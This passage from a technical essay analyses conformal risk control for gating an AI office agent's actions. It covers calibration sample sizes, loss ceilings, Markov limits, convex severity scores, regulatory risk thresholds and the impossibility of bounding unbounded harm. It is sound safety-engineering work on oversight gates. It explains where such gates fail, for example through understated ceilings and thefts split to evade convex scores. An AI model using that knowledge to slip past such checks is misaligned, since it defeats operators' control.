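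This is mostly a weakness of the simple bound, which Bates and colleagues include only as an illustration. Its margin has to be wide enough for any distribution of losses between 0 and B, including an even chance of losing nothing or $10,000, which has a standard deviation of $5,000. If a $10,000 error happens once in 2,000 actions, the standard deviation of the loss per action is only about $224.

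If harm is all or nothing, the operator can use the binomial distribution directly. An expected loss above $5 then means an error rate above 1 in 2,000. At a rate of exactly 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ, which falls to 10% at n = 4,605. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the general formula, which for a loss of 0 or B is n ≥ log(δ)/log(1 − α/B). A few errors in the calibration data raise the requirement for both kinds of guarantee:

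| $10,000 errors that run in calibration | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,999 | 4,605 |
| 1 | 3,999 | about 7,800 |
| 4 | 9,999 | about 16,000 |

High confidence therefore costs roughly twice as much data here, which seems a fair price for an operator who will calibrate only once.

### Why steady losses need less data

The office agent's losses can fall between zero and the maximum. Suppose it makes $100 errors in 1% of its actions and no larger ones. Its average loss is $1 per action, the same as from one $10,000 error in every 10,000 actions. Losses from the $100 errors vary much less from action to action, so a sample of them is better evidence about the true average. A bound that uses only the sample average does not reflect this difference. For example, a tighter version of Hoeffding's inequality needs about 9,600 cases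 to show with 90% confidence that the expected loss is below $5, whichever kind of error produced the $1 average.

A bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which Bates and colleagues recommend for bounded losses other than 0 or 1, adapts to the variance and needs only about 6,000 cases when the errors are the steady $100 ones. It works like a series of bets. Divide all losses by B, and let R be a candidate for the expected loss. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each case that its loss L will be below R. Each case multiplies the gambler's money by

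1 − ν(L − R),

where ν is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. If the true expected loss is R or more, these bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%. If the gambler does reach $10, the operator can rule out R with 90% confidence. The gambler bets more when earlier losses have varied little, so steady losses settle the question sooner.

But low variance in the sample cannot rule out a severe error that hasn't happened yet. A $5 budget corresponds to R = 0.0005, so even a case with no loss multiplies the money by at most 1.0005. Reaching $10 takes about 4,600 such cases, essentially the same number as the binomial requirement.

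In simulations by Bates and colleagues, with a million repetitions per setting, the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound was the tightest of the rigorous bounds for losses spread between 0 and 1, and about as good as the best alternative for 0-or-1 losses. The researchers suggest that 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases are enough to bring the bound within 10% of the true expected loss. That is far too few for rare all-or-nothing harm. Getting that close takes nearly 200 observed errors, which at a rate of 1 in 1,000 means nearly 200,000 cases.

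### Counting only what the next case can still lose

CRC adds the same B at every λ, even when a higher λ lowers the most that a case can lose. Suppose every action is a payment and the gate runs only payments below $10,000 × (1 − λ). At λ = 0.6, no payment that runs can lose more than $4,000, but CRC still adds $10,000.

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, let the ceiling depend on λ instead. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, call this envelope CRC and then improve on it. With 999 calibration payments and a budget of $5, the observed losses plus the ceiling can total at most $5,000. CRC would stop every payment. Envelope CRC adds only the spending limit to the observed losses, so it sets the limit at $5,000 if the calibration data contain no fraud and at $4,000 if they contain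 one fraudulent payment of $1,000.

The further improvement, which Bai and Ramdas call recertification, uses budget that the rule leaves over. If we hold out each of any n + 1 possible cases in turn and calibrate a valid rule on the rest, the held-out losses add up to at most (n + 1)α, and often to less. Bai and Ramdas divide the remainder equally among the cases and loosen the threshold until some case's loss would grow by more than its share. The operator doesn't know the new case, so the threshold has to pass this test for every case that could come next. The resulting rule keeps expected loss within budget and is never more cautious than CRC. The operator can then repeat the step.

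They work through a small example in which severe cases have a loss of 1 − λ, mild cases have half that loss, and the budget is 0.5. With two mild calibration cases, CRC chooses λ = 0.5 and envelope CRC chooses 0.25. If the new case is severe, holding out each of the three cases in turn under envelope CRC gives losses of 0.75, 0.3 and 0.3. These total 1.35, which is 0.15 below the allowance of 1.5, so each loss can rise by 0.05. Raising the severe loss from 0.75 to 0.80 lowers λ to 0.20. A mild new case would permit an even lower λ, so the severe case sets the value. Further rounds bring λ down towards 0.125.

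Bai and Ramdas also ran a study on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. For each image, the system names one class, names a group, or gives up and returns all 100 classes. A wrong answer has a loss of up to 1. They tried two kinds of caution. One gives every image the same random mix of the three answers, so a more cautious mix lowers the largest possible expected loss. The other gives more specific answers when the classifier is more confident, so a confident mistake can cost the full 1 at every setting except the most cautious. With 50 calibration images and 300 random splits of the data, the average number of classes in an answer was:

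| Kind of caution | Loss budget | CRC | Envelope CRC | After 500 rounds of recertification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix for every image | 2% | 99.5 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Same mix for every image | 15% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Based on confidence | 2% | 55.1 | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| Based on confidence | 15% | 10.8 | 10.8 | 8.9 |

The 2% budget is just above the minimum of 1/51, or 1.96%. With the same mix for every image, CRC almost always returned all 100 classes at this budget, and the envelope made a large difference. All of the gain with confidence-based caution came from recertification, and the envelope made no difference. These gains make the system more useful but no safer, since they come from using more of the budget. In the last row, the average loss rose from 14.2% to 14.95%.

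What the gate's threshold controls therefore matters for severe harm. Tightening a spending limit lowers the largest possible loss, but tightening a threshold on risk scores usually doesn't, because a $10,000 fraud could have a very low score and get through at any setting that lets anything through. The envelope is then $10,000 at all of these settings, and recertification cannot get below the minimum of B/α either.

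No rule that works for all exchangeable data can let through a possible loss above (n + 1)α, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the budget for expected loss. This follows from a lemma of Bai and Ramdas. Suppose an operator with a $5 budget lets every action run after seeing 999 harmless calibration cases. If 999 harmless cases and one $10,000 error arrive in random order, the error comes last one time in 1,000, and the operator lets it run. The expected loss is then at least $10, twice the budget. Assuming independent draws reduces the number of cases needed, but it remains large. An error that occurs once in n + 1 actions is missing from about 37% of samples of size n, so a rule that runs everything after a clean sample still needs at least about 740 cases in this example, compared with 1,999 for CRC.

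### The incentive to understate the ceiling

The operator chooses B, the largest possible loss, and CRC does not check that choice. If a fraudulent payment costs $10,000, declaring a ceiling of $1,000 instead of $10,000 reduces the minimum number of calibration cases from 1,999 to 199. The gate can then run more actions on the same data, which makes the agent look more useful but does not reduce the loss from a fraudulent payment.

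The proof of Theorem 1 shows how much this can weaken the guarantee. Let B′ be the declared ceiling and B the true one. When a setting passes the rule with B′, the true total over all n + 1 cases can exceed (n + 1)α by up to B − B′. The rest of the proof goes through with a larger budget, so

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + (B − B′)/(n + 1).

With 199 cases, the limit is $5 + $9,000/200 = $50 per action, ten times the $5 the operator believes it to be. With 9,999 cases, it is $5.90. Understating the largest possible loss therefore does the most damage when data are scarce, which is also when the operator has the most to gain from understating it.

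The operator is unlikely to discover the mistake from calibration data. Severe losses are rare, so the operator would expect to see 199 harmless cases under either ceiling. Setting B from observed losses is therefore risky. Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026) do this in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, where they use CRC on predictions of energies and forces in silicon crystals. They treat B as adjustable, setting it first to 0.95 and then to 0.8 times the largest calibration loss. Theorem 1 doesn't cover either choice, because at least one loss is above the ceiling.

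Fisher and colleagues found that the choice made little difference and that the average loss stayed close to its target. This is to be expected with 120 calibration cases, because going from 0.95 to 0.8 changes the left-hand side of the rule by only about 0.1% of the largest loss. For the office agent, however, B/(n + 1) can use up the whole budget. If its calibration data contained no harmful actions, the same method would give a ceiling of zero, and the gate could allow every action after a single harmless case.

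An operator can also lower B, the largest possible loss, by restricting what the agent can do. If the bank refuses any payment above $1,000, and no other action can cost more, then B is $1,000 and 199 cases can be enough. A reviewer should therefore look for something that prevents larger losses, such as a bank limit, because a clean record doesn't show that they are impossible. If nothing prevents them, the operator has no finite B to declare. Capping the loss at $1,000 only in the formula would satisfy the theorem, but the bound would exclude any harm above the cap.

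## What a bound on average harm still permits

If the severity scores are right and the declared ceiling is high enough, CRC limits more than the average. A gate cannot let large losses through often without pushing the average above the budget. Markov's inequality gives the exact limit. For any loss L that is never negative and any severity c,

P(L ≥ c) ≤ E[L]/c ≤ α/c.

Replacing every loss of at least c with exactly c, and every smaller loss with zero, cannot raise the average. The new average is c · P(L ≥ c), so the original average is at least that large.

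If an office agent has a harm budget of $5 per action, the probability of losing $10,000 or more is at most 1 in 2,000 per action, and the probability of losing $1,000,000 or more is at most 1 in 200,000. A 1% limit on the frequency of errors would allow a $10,000 loss in one action out of 100, which is 20 times as often.

This suggests that correct scoring already limits catastrophe, and that an operator who scores harm properly needs nothing else. Markov's inequality is a theorem, but the argument also needs these premises:

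- The scores measure the true harm of every outcome, however bad.
- A probability that is small for one action is still small enough over a whole deployment.
- Two gates with the same expected harm are equally acceptable.
- The gate in use has an expected harm within the budget.
- Whoever bears a large loss can carry on afterwards.

Scoring errors are common, but suppose for now that there are none. The other premises can still fail.

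### Small probabilities and many actions

Over 100,000 actions, a limit of 1 in 2,000 allows 50 expected losses of $10,000, or $500,000 in total. Expected losses can reach this limit. With 9,999 calibration cases and a $10,000 ceiling, the $5 budget allows four fraudulent payments in the calibration data. Suppose the agent makes no other errors, proposes fraudulent payments often enough for the budget to bind, and never gives two actions the same risk score. Then the probability that a new action is a fraudulent payment that runs is exactly 5 in 10,000, so the operator should expect all 50 losses. The budget of 0.01 that Feng and colleagues use as an example similarly allows 1,000 harmful actions in 100,000 proposals.

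TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter on acceptable risk, describes a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. On average, 1,000 such cars would cause one death per century and 10 million would cause 100 deaths a year, although the risk from each car is the same.

Other industries set risk limits per unit of exposure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that aviation uses flight-hours and the nuclear industry uses reactor-years, and that a shorter period calls for a stricter limit. US aviation allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, or one per 114,155 years of continuous flight. An agent that takes one action a minute and loses a $10,000 payment to theft once in 2,000 actions does so about every 33 hours. Such a loss is far less serious than a plane crash, but few operators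 would guess its frequency from "1 in 2,000".

A smaller budget can limit the chance of a large loss, but it requires more calibration data. Setting the budget at p × $10,000/N is enough to keep the chance of any $10,000 loss in N actions below p. For a 1% chance over 100,000 actions, that is a tenth of a cent per action. CRC requires n + 1 to be at least B/α, the loss ceiling divided by the budget, which equals N/p if the ceiling is also $10,000. The operator would therefore need about 10 million calibration cases, 100 times the number of actions in the deployment.

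Treating the whole deployment as a single case does not help because it requires the same amount of data. A 1% limit on deployments with a $10,000 loss requires at least 99 past deployments.

Another approach is to set a total limit and divide it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among a model's capabilities, with more for coding, for example, than for another capability. The Dutch approach to flood and industrial safety is similar. According to TU Delft, the usual Dutch limit for a single hazardous installation corresponds to a national limit shared among 1,000 independent sites. Dividing a total gives each site a limit of the right scale, but it does not show whether the site meets that limit. Dutch authorities rely on engineering models for that, because an accident rate of 1 in 10 million per year is too low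 to check by observation. CRC is attractive because it needs no such model, but without one it can use only cases that have already happened.

### Trading small losses for large ones

A budget of $5 per action allows very different kinds of harm. Each row below uses the whole budget, so the expected total harm over 100,000 actions is $500,000. The last column gives the standard deviation of that total if the actions are independent.

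| Size of each loss | How often | Expected number | Typical deviation from $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Every action | 100,000 | $0 |
| $100 | 1 in 20 | 5,000 | $7,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50 | $71,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | $707,000 |

In the first row, the company can treat the losses as a running cost. In the last row, it has a 61% chance of losing nothing and a 9% chance of losing at least $2 million.

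CRC can also move a gate from one row towards another without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose that duplicate orders at $100 each use up $4 of the $5 budget, and fraudulent payments at $10,000 each use up the remaining $1. The gate then lets through about 10 fraudulent payments in 100,000 actions. If the company fixes the fault that caused the duplicate orders and recalibrates with the same budget, CRC loosens the gate until fraud alone costs about $5 per action, assuming the agent proposes enough of it. The gate then lets through about 50 fraudulent payments in 100,000 actions, even though the agent has become more reliable.

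Expected harm on the operator's own scale is still $5 per action, and the looser gate lets more useful work through. An operator who objects must think that one $10,000 theft is worse than 100 duplicate orders, and the scores should then reflect that. The operator could also prevent the trade by lowering the budget whenever the agent improves, or by setting a separate limit for severe events.

The average doesn't depend on who bears the loss, either. A total loss of $500,000 could be a small nuisance to every customer or the life savings of a few. Safety regulators usually address this with a second limit, on the risk to each person. TU Delft describes the Dutch rule for new industrial sites, under which nobody living nearby may face a risk of death above 1 in a million per year, whatever the expected number of deaths.

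### One gate, calibrated once

Like the budget itself, the limit α/c holds only on average over calibration sets. In the example with 9,999 calibration cases, if the data are independent, about 3% of calibration sets produce a gate that lets fraudulent payments through at more than twice the rate of 1 in 2,000. An operator with such a gate should expect more than 100 fraudulent payments in 100,000 actions.

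This premise is the easiest to fix, because an operator with enough data can instead use the high-confidence method of Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues. Markov's inequality then applies to the gate in use, but the limit is still only 1 in 2,000 per action.

### Losses that end everything

Expected harm is an average over many hypothetical copies of a company running the same gate. A real company experiences only one sequence of events, and some events would put it out of business.

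A budget of $5 in expected loss per action allows a $1,000,000 loss once every 200,000 actions on average. Suppose a loss of that size would bankrupt the company. If each action earns $6, the agent makes an expected profit of $1 per action, but the company has a 61% chance of surviving 100,000 actions and a 0.7% chance of surviving a million.

For an insurer that covered all 1,000 companies, however, $5 per action is the right number, because it could pay for each loss out of everyone's premiums. Whether the average is a good guide depends on whether someone can pool the losses, and nobody can do that for a disaster that affects everyone at once. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that collects risk limits from many industries, makes this argument about advanced AI. It concludes that the tolerable risk should be considerably lower than for a collapsing skyscraper,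 because everyone's lives are at stake and there are no second chances.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify neglecting reasonable efforts to avoid them. Taken literally, this is hard to apply to a gate, since almost any action has some tiny chance of leading to disaster. The paper also recommends combining likelihood with severity to decide which risks are intolerable.

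A defender of expected harm can answer that the ruinous loss was scored too low. Bankruptcy costs the owners all their future profits as well as the $1,000,000. If those profits are worth $20 million, the severity is $21 million, and a $5 budget allows such a loss at most once in 4.2 million actions. I think this answer is correct, but it makes the guarantee depend on a guess about the value of everything that would have come later. That value may be uncertain by a factor of ten for a company. CRC also needs a finite upper limit on the loss, and people disagree about whether the loss from human extinction has one.

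### The case for counting only totals

Many operators can survive every loss on their scale. They have good reason to be risk-neutral, which means caring only about the expected total loss. A large bank that loses $500,000 a year to an agent's errors has little reason to care whether the losses come from 50 thefts or 5,000 duplicate orders. If it pays extra to avoid the thefts, it will end up with less money on average.

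The same argument applies to lives. Suppose a regulator can afford to prevent either one accident that would kill 100 people or 150 separate accidents that would each kill one. Special concern about large accidents could lead it to prevent the single large one, and 50 more people would die than if it had prevented the 150 small ones.

Assessors at the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had two measures of the risk to the public from chemical plants and similar sites. One was the expected number of deaths, and the other gave extra weight to large accidents. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE told assessors to base their judgements on expected deaths, because research had questioned the use of a mathematical formula for aversion to large accidents.

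The case for risk neutrality is strongest when a large harm is no worse than the sum of its parts, but often it is worse. A flood that kills 1,000 people may also destroy the hospitals that would have treated the survivors, and a company that loses $1,000,000 in one day may have to sell assets cheaply. These further effects are also harms, so even a risk-neutral operator should include them in the score.

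### Convex severity scores

A severity scale is convex if a harm ten times as large scores more than ten times as much. An operator might choose one because large harms have further effects, or simply because of a stronger wish to avoid them. One simple choice is to square the cost:

score = (cost in dollars)² / 100.

A $100 error still scores 100, but a $10,000 error scores 1,000,000 instead of 10,000. CRC still works because stopping an action reduces its loss to zero. Markov's inequality now applies to the scores, so with a budget of 5 points per action, the probability of a $10,000 error is at most 5/1,000,000, or 1 in 200,000.

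The operator could get the same limit by keeping the dollar scale and cutting the budget to five cents. The difference lies in how each option treats smaller errors:

| Scale and budget | Limit on $100 errors | Limit on $10,000 errors | Guaranteed average cost | Minimum calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, $5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 | $5 | 1,999 |
| Dollars, $0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 | $0.05 | 199,999 |
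| Squared, 5 points | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200,000 | $22.36 | 199,999 |

The squared scale gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. With 399,999 calibration cases, it would allow either 10,000 duplicate orders or one fraudulent payment in the calibration data, while the five-cent budget would allow only 100 duplicate orders or one fraudulent payment. But the squared scale also allows more small losses, so an agent that wasted $22 on every action would still be within the budget of 5 points. To prevent this, the operator can run CRC on both scales, with budgets of $5 and 5 points, and use the more cautious threshold.

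Convex scores do not reduce the need for data. The ceiling on the squared scale is 1,000,000 points instead of 10,000, so the protection and the minimum number of cases both rise by a factor of 100. No choice of scores avoids this. The gate can run anything only if B/(n + 1) is at most α, so the Markov limit on the probability of the worst harm, α/B, is at least 1/(n + 1). If the worst outcome is the loss of a $1,000,000 database, its squared score is 10 billion points, and the operator would need 2 billion cases.

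Convex scores can be workable if the threshold controls the size of payments and the ceiling on the score varies with the threshold, as in the envelope version of CRC that Bai and Ramdas improve on. With 9,999 calibration cases on the squared scale, standard CRC would stop every payment. If the calibration data contain no fraud, the envelope version would allow payments of up to $2,236, because a payment of that size scores 50,000 points, the permitted total. Cutting a spending limit to a tenth reduces the ceiling on this scale to a hundredth, so hard limits help even more under a convex scale than under a dollar scale.

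Convex scores have practical weaknesses too. Squaring magnifies mistakes, so a harm that the operator underestimates by a factor of 3 gets a score 9 times too low. An attacker can also lower the score by splitting up a $10,000 theft, since 100 thefts of $100 score only one hundredth as much in total. The operator therefore has to add up the money lost in a whole run or incident before squaring it.

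### Aversion to large accidents in safety rules

Safety regulators have used limits of this kind for decades. They often plot the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least n people, and require it to stay below a line. In the version that TU Delft describes, the rule is

P(at least n deaths) ≤ C/nᵇ,

where C sets the height of the line and b its steepness. With b = 1 the rule is risk-neutral, and it has the same form as the limit α/c from Markov's inequality. An expected-harm bound is somewhat stronger than such a line. If a gate's losses just met the line $5/c at every severity from $5 to a $10,000 ceiling, they would average about $43 per action.

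With b = 2 the rule is risk-averse, since an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. Squared severity scores give a limit of this form. The Dutch rule for industrial sites has b = 2 and C = 1/1,000, so accidents that kill at least 10 people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and those that kill at least 100 at most once in 10 million years. The Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues cite as an example of aversion to large accidents gives the same numbers.

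A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed another rule, which limits the expected number of deaths per year plus three times its standard deviation. TU Delft compares a system that has a 1% chance per year of killing one person with one that has a 0.01% chance of killing 100. Both have an expected 0.01 deaths per year, but the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. The committee's measure is therefore about ten times as high for the system with the rarer, larger accident (3.01) as for the other (0.31).

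Regulators disagree widely about how strict to be. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, acceptable annual probabilities for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The theory of convex scores does not determine how strict to be, because the steepness of the scale is a value judgement.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Work on the most capable AI models has barely addressed this question, because developers have mostly set limits on what a model can do. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues recommend using such limits to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, with a larger safety margin for more serious or less reversible harms, but they do not propose a particular scale.

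*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers eventually express their risk tolerance as probability times severity. If severity is a plain count of deaths or dollars, this measure is risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is as acceptable as a 0.001% chance of a million. For the near term, the framework suggests setting a probability limit for a described scenario, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This at least prevents developers from offsetting an increase in major harms with a reduction in minor ones.

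Averaging the scores from some severity scales for AI harms would produce the opposite of aversion. Raman and colleagues suggest graded scales with levels such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths, and discuss a framework that uses a logarithmic scale to convey how quickly damage can escalate. If each level scores one point more than the last, ten times as many deaths add only one point, so an average would give large disasters far too little weight.

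Published commitments are even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on expressing its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework defines severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no probability for any specific risk. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), calls for signatories to set a measurable threshold for each systemic risk they identify. Separate thresholds prevent a developer from offsetting more of one kind of harm with less of another, but a threshold that limits only the expected harm from cyberattacks would still allow one enormous attack in place of many small ones.

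## Why unbounded harm cannot be bounded from data alone

CRC needs a finite ceiling B, and for some harms nobody can name one. A company may have no idea how much a leaked database could cost it in lawsuits, and there is no agreed upper limit on the damage from a large cyberattack. No amount of calibration data can make up for the missing ceiling. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that if a quantity can be arbitrarily large and the statistician knows nothing else about its distribution, no finite sample gives a useful upper limit on its mean.

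Bates and colleagues give an exact version for nonnegative losses. Suppose a method takes n independent losses from the same distribution and returns an upper limit on that distribution's mean. If the limit is at or above the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean, then it is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the losses come from. A method that ignores the data and returns zero with probability δ and infinity otherwise meets this standard, and no valid method returns a finite limit more often.

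### A loss absent from most samples

The core of the proof needs only two possible outcomes. Suppose an action costs nothing, except that with probability 1/(10n) it costs v, where n is the number of calibration cases. The probability that the calibration data contain no loss at all is

(1 − 1/(10n))ⁿ ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%.

The mean loss is v/(10n), which can be as large as one likes. With n = 1,000, the loss occurs once in 10,000 actions:

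| Size of the loss (v) | Mean harm per action | Samples with no loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1 | 90% |
| $1,000,000 | $100 | 90% |
| $1,000,000,000 | $100,000 | 90% |

In all three rows, nine operators out of ten have the same data, a list of 1,000 zeros, so any method has to return the same limit for that list in every row. A limit of $5 is too low whenever v is above $50,000, and even a more cautious limit of $5,000 is too low once v is above $50 million.

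A larger sample does not solve the problem, because the loss can always be rarer. A million zeros are still compatible with a loss that occurs once in 10 million actions. The failure rate can also be higher than 90%, since a loss with probability 1/(1,000n) is absent from 99.9% of samples of size n. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) describes the general result that confidence sets that are always bounded have a confidence level of zero. If a method always returns a finite limit, some distribution of harm makes that limit wrong almost every time.

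The argument also holds when the record contains harmful errors. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues start from any distribution and move a small share ε of the probability to one enormous value. A sample of n cases avoids that value with probability at least 1 − nε, so the data usually look the same as before, but the mean can now be arbitrarily large. An operator whose 1,000 actions include ten duplicate orders at $100 each can estimate the cost of duplicate orders fairly well, but cannot use the same data to limit the cost of rarer errors.

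Some other summaries of a distribution are less sensitive to rare extreme values. In *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, Medarametla and Candès (2021) use a similar two-valued example to explain why they study the median instead of the mean. When 100 independent losses are sorted, the interval from the 40th to the 61st contains the true median with at least 95% confidence under any distribution, because a few extreme values cannot move the middle. The median is of little use for an agent, since most actions do no harm and the median loss is therefore zero. The frequency of harm is more useful, because a record without harm lets us bound how often harm occurs, though not how severe it could be.

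### A gate without a ceiling

The theorem is about confidence limits, whereas CRC guarantees only that the loss stays within budget on average over calibration sets. That weaker guarantee is also impossible without a ceiling on the loss. For any budget, CRC's correction for the unseen case exceeds it once B is large enough, and CRC then stops everything.

No other rule can do better. Take any rule for setting a gate from n independent cases, and suppose that on some ordinary stream of actions it runs the next action with probability r. Now give a random share p of the actions a hidden flaw that costs v if they run and leaves their risk scores unchanged. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, none of the calibration cases has the flaw, and the rule sets the gate exactly as before. The next action has the flaw with probability p, and the gate runs it with probability r, because its score is no different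 from the others. The expected loss is therefore at least

(1 − p)ⁿ · p · r · v.

For n = 1,000, p = 1/10,000 and r = 1/2, a flaw that costs $1 million gives an expected loss of at least $45 per action, nine times a $5 budget. A flaw that costs $1 billion gives at least $45,000. As long as r is above zero, a large enough cost v pushes the expected loss above any budget. Only a rule that never runs anything keeps the guarantee for every distribution of harm, so CRC is not needlessly strict when it stops everything. The earlier lemma of Bai and Ramdas leads to the same conclusion, since an unbounded loss can exceed the lemma's limit of (n + 1)α for every n.

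The guarantee in expectation is slightly harder to meet than the high-confidence one. With δ = 10%, an operator could satisfy the high-confidence guarantee by ignoring the data and opening the gate completely one time in ten. Under a guarantee in expectation, the harm from those openings counts in full, and it has no upper limit.

This argument requires that the flaw leave the risk score unchanged. If the risk model scores every catastrophic action above the cut-off, the gate stops them all and v does not matter. An operator may have good reason to believe this, for example if the model flags every payment to an unfamiliar account. But calibration data without catastrophes cannot confirm it, so it remains an assumption, as a ceiling on harm does.

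### Data can show that harm is too high

The impossibility runs in only one direction. An operator can show that mean harm exceeds a level even when harm has no ceiling. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, study tests that do this for any quantity that cannot be negative, without assumptions about its variance or tail. One of the tests uses a statistic that Wang and Zhao published in 2003 and conjectured to be valid for samples of any size, which Zhu and Duchi prove. For a budget α, it is the largest value, over all t from 0 to 1, of the product

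W(t) = (1 + t(L₁/α − 1)) · (1 + t(L₂/α − 1)) · … · (1 + t(Lₙ/α − 1)).

If the true mean is within the budget, this maximum reaches 100 with probability at most 1%. Suppose that 1,000 actions include four thefts of $10,000 each, for an average loss of $40 per action. With a budget of α = $5, the maximum is about 124, so the operator can be more than 99% confident that the true mean is above $5. With only one theft, the average loss is $10, but the maximum is about 1.2, which is almost no evidence that the true mean is above $5.

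The betting argument behind the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound explains the asymmetry. For a fixed t, W(t) is the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that losses will exceed the budget. The worst result for this gambler is a loss of zero, which multiplies the money by 1 − t, so the gambler never goes into debt. To show that harm is low, a gambler has to bet that losses will stay below the budget. If losses have no ceiling, a single large enough loss puts this gambler in debt, however small the bet. The proof requires that the gambler's money never fall below zero, so it fails in this case.

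These tests suit an operator who wants an alarm on a gate already in use. Zhu and Duchi also mention certifying that average spending does not exceed a budget, but their assumptions do not allow that conclusion. A test that finds no overspending does not show that spending is within budget, however many cases it uses.

Even detecting that expected harm exceeds the budget can be slow if harm has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are common enough to dominate the average. Suppose the probability of a loss above x falls like x^(−a), with a tail index a between 1 and 2. Zhu and Duchi show that the smallest excess a test can reliably detect from n samples shrinks like n^(−(a−1)/a), compared with n^(−1/2) when the variance is finite. Halving the detectable excess takes four times as much data with finite variance, eight times as much at a = 1.5, and about 2,000 times as much at a = 1.1.

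### Finding a ceiling in the structure of the system

Bounding the mean from above therefore requires an assumption as well as data. The most direct assumption is a ceiling, for which the operator must know that no loss can exceed B.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, work on software that estimates a system's average cost by running a formal model of it many times. When costs have no known upper limit, no sound statistical method gives an interval for the mean, so they look for a limit in the model's description. If no state costs more than $10 and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps, the run cannot cost much more than $10,000.

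Runs without a step limit are harder to bound. Budde and colleagues prove that the error from ignoring very costly runs can still be controlled, given bounds on the number of states, the largest cost and the smallest probability of any transition. But the resulting limits are too loose to use, so in practice they recommend guaranteed lower limits on the mean, which approach the true value as the number of runs grows. The problem is worse for an office agent, because nobody has a complete model of the banks, customers and attackers it deals with. A bank limit can cap its payments, but there may be no comparable cap for leaked data.

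### Knowing how variable harm is

A second assumption limits the ratio of the standard deviation of the loss to its mean, known as the coefficient of variation. Write ρ for this ratio and R for the true mean. For losses that are never negative, Bates and colleagues use an inequality by Pinelis and Utev. For any t between 0 and R,

P(sample average ≤ t) ≤ exp( −n/(ρ² + 1) · [1 + (t/R) · log(t/(eR))] ).

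To get an upper limit, the operator substitutes the observed average for t and finds the largest R for which the right-hand side is at least δ. If ρ is about 45, so that ρ² + 1 is 2,000, and δ is 10%, the limit is 4.7 times the observed average with 10,000 cases, 1.4 times with 100,000, and 1.1 times with a million.

The inequality doesn't include a ceiling on harm, but knowing ρ rules out the two-valued example in another way. If the mean is above zero, harm must occur on average in at least one action in ρ² + 1. An operator who knows that ρ² + 1 is at most 2,000 therefore knows that harm either never happens or happens on average at least once in 2,000 actions. For a clean record of n actions, the right-hand side is exp(−n/(ρ² + 1)), whatever R is. If ρ² + 1 is 2,000, it falls below 10% after 4,606 harmless actions, and the upper limit on expected harm drops to zero. Few operators would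 conclude from such a record that their agent never does harm, which suggests that few of them know ρ.

The ratio also implies something about the size of incidents. By definition, ρ² + 1 equals E[L²]/R², so

(ρ² + 1) · R = E[L²]/E[L].

The right-hand side is the average size of a loss when each loss is weighted by its size. It is the expected size of the incident behind a dollar picked at random from all the harm the agent will ever do. With R = $5 and ρ² + 1 = 2,000, it is $10,000. The operator no longer needs to know the worst possible loss, but does need to know the size of the incidents that cause most of the harm. If those incidents are disasters that have never happened, their size may be no easier to determine than the worst possible loss.

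Bates and colleagues' theorem assumes a single limit on ρ that holds at every setting. A typical gate violates this assumption because ρ grows without limit as the gate tightens and harm becomes rarer. Their proof uses the limit only at the setting where expected loss equals the budget, so knowing ρ there would be enough, but the operator does not know which setting that is.

When ρ is unknown, Bates and colleagues suggest trying a range of values or estimating it from the sample. Like the sample average, an estimate of ρ can be far too low when the sample contains no rare disasters. Suppose an agent makes $100 errors in 1% of its actions and causes a $10 million disaster in one action out of 100,000. About 90% of samples of 10,000 actions contain no disaster. In a typical sample without a disaster, the average loss is about $1, the estimated ρ is about 10, and the 90% upper limit on the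 mean is about $1.26. The true mean is $101, and the true ρ is above 300.

### Limits on a higher moment

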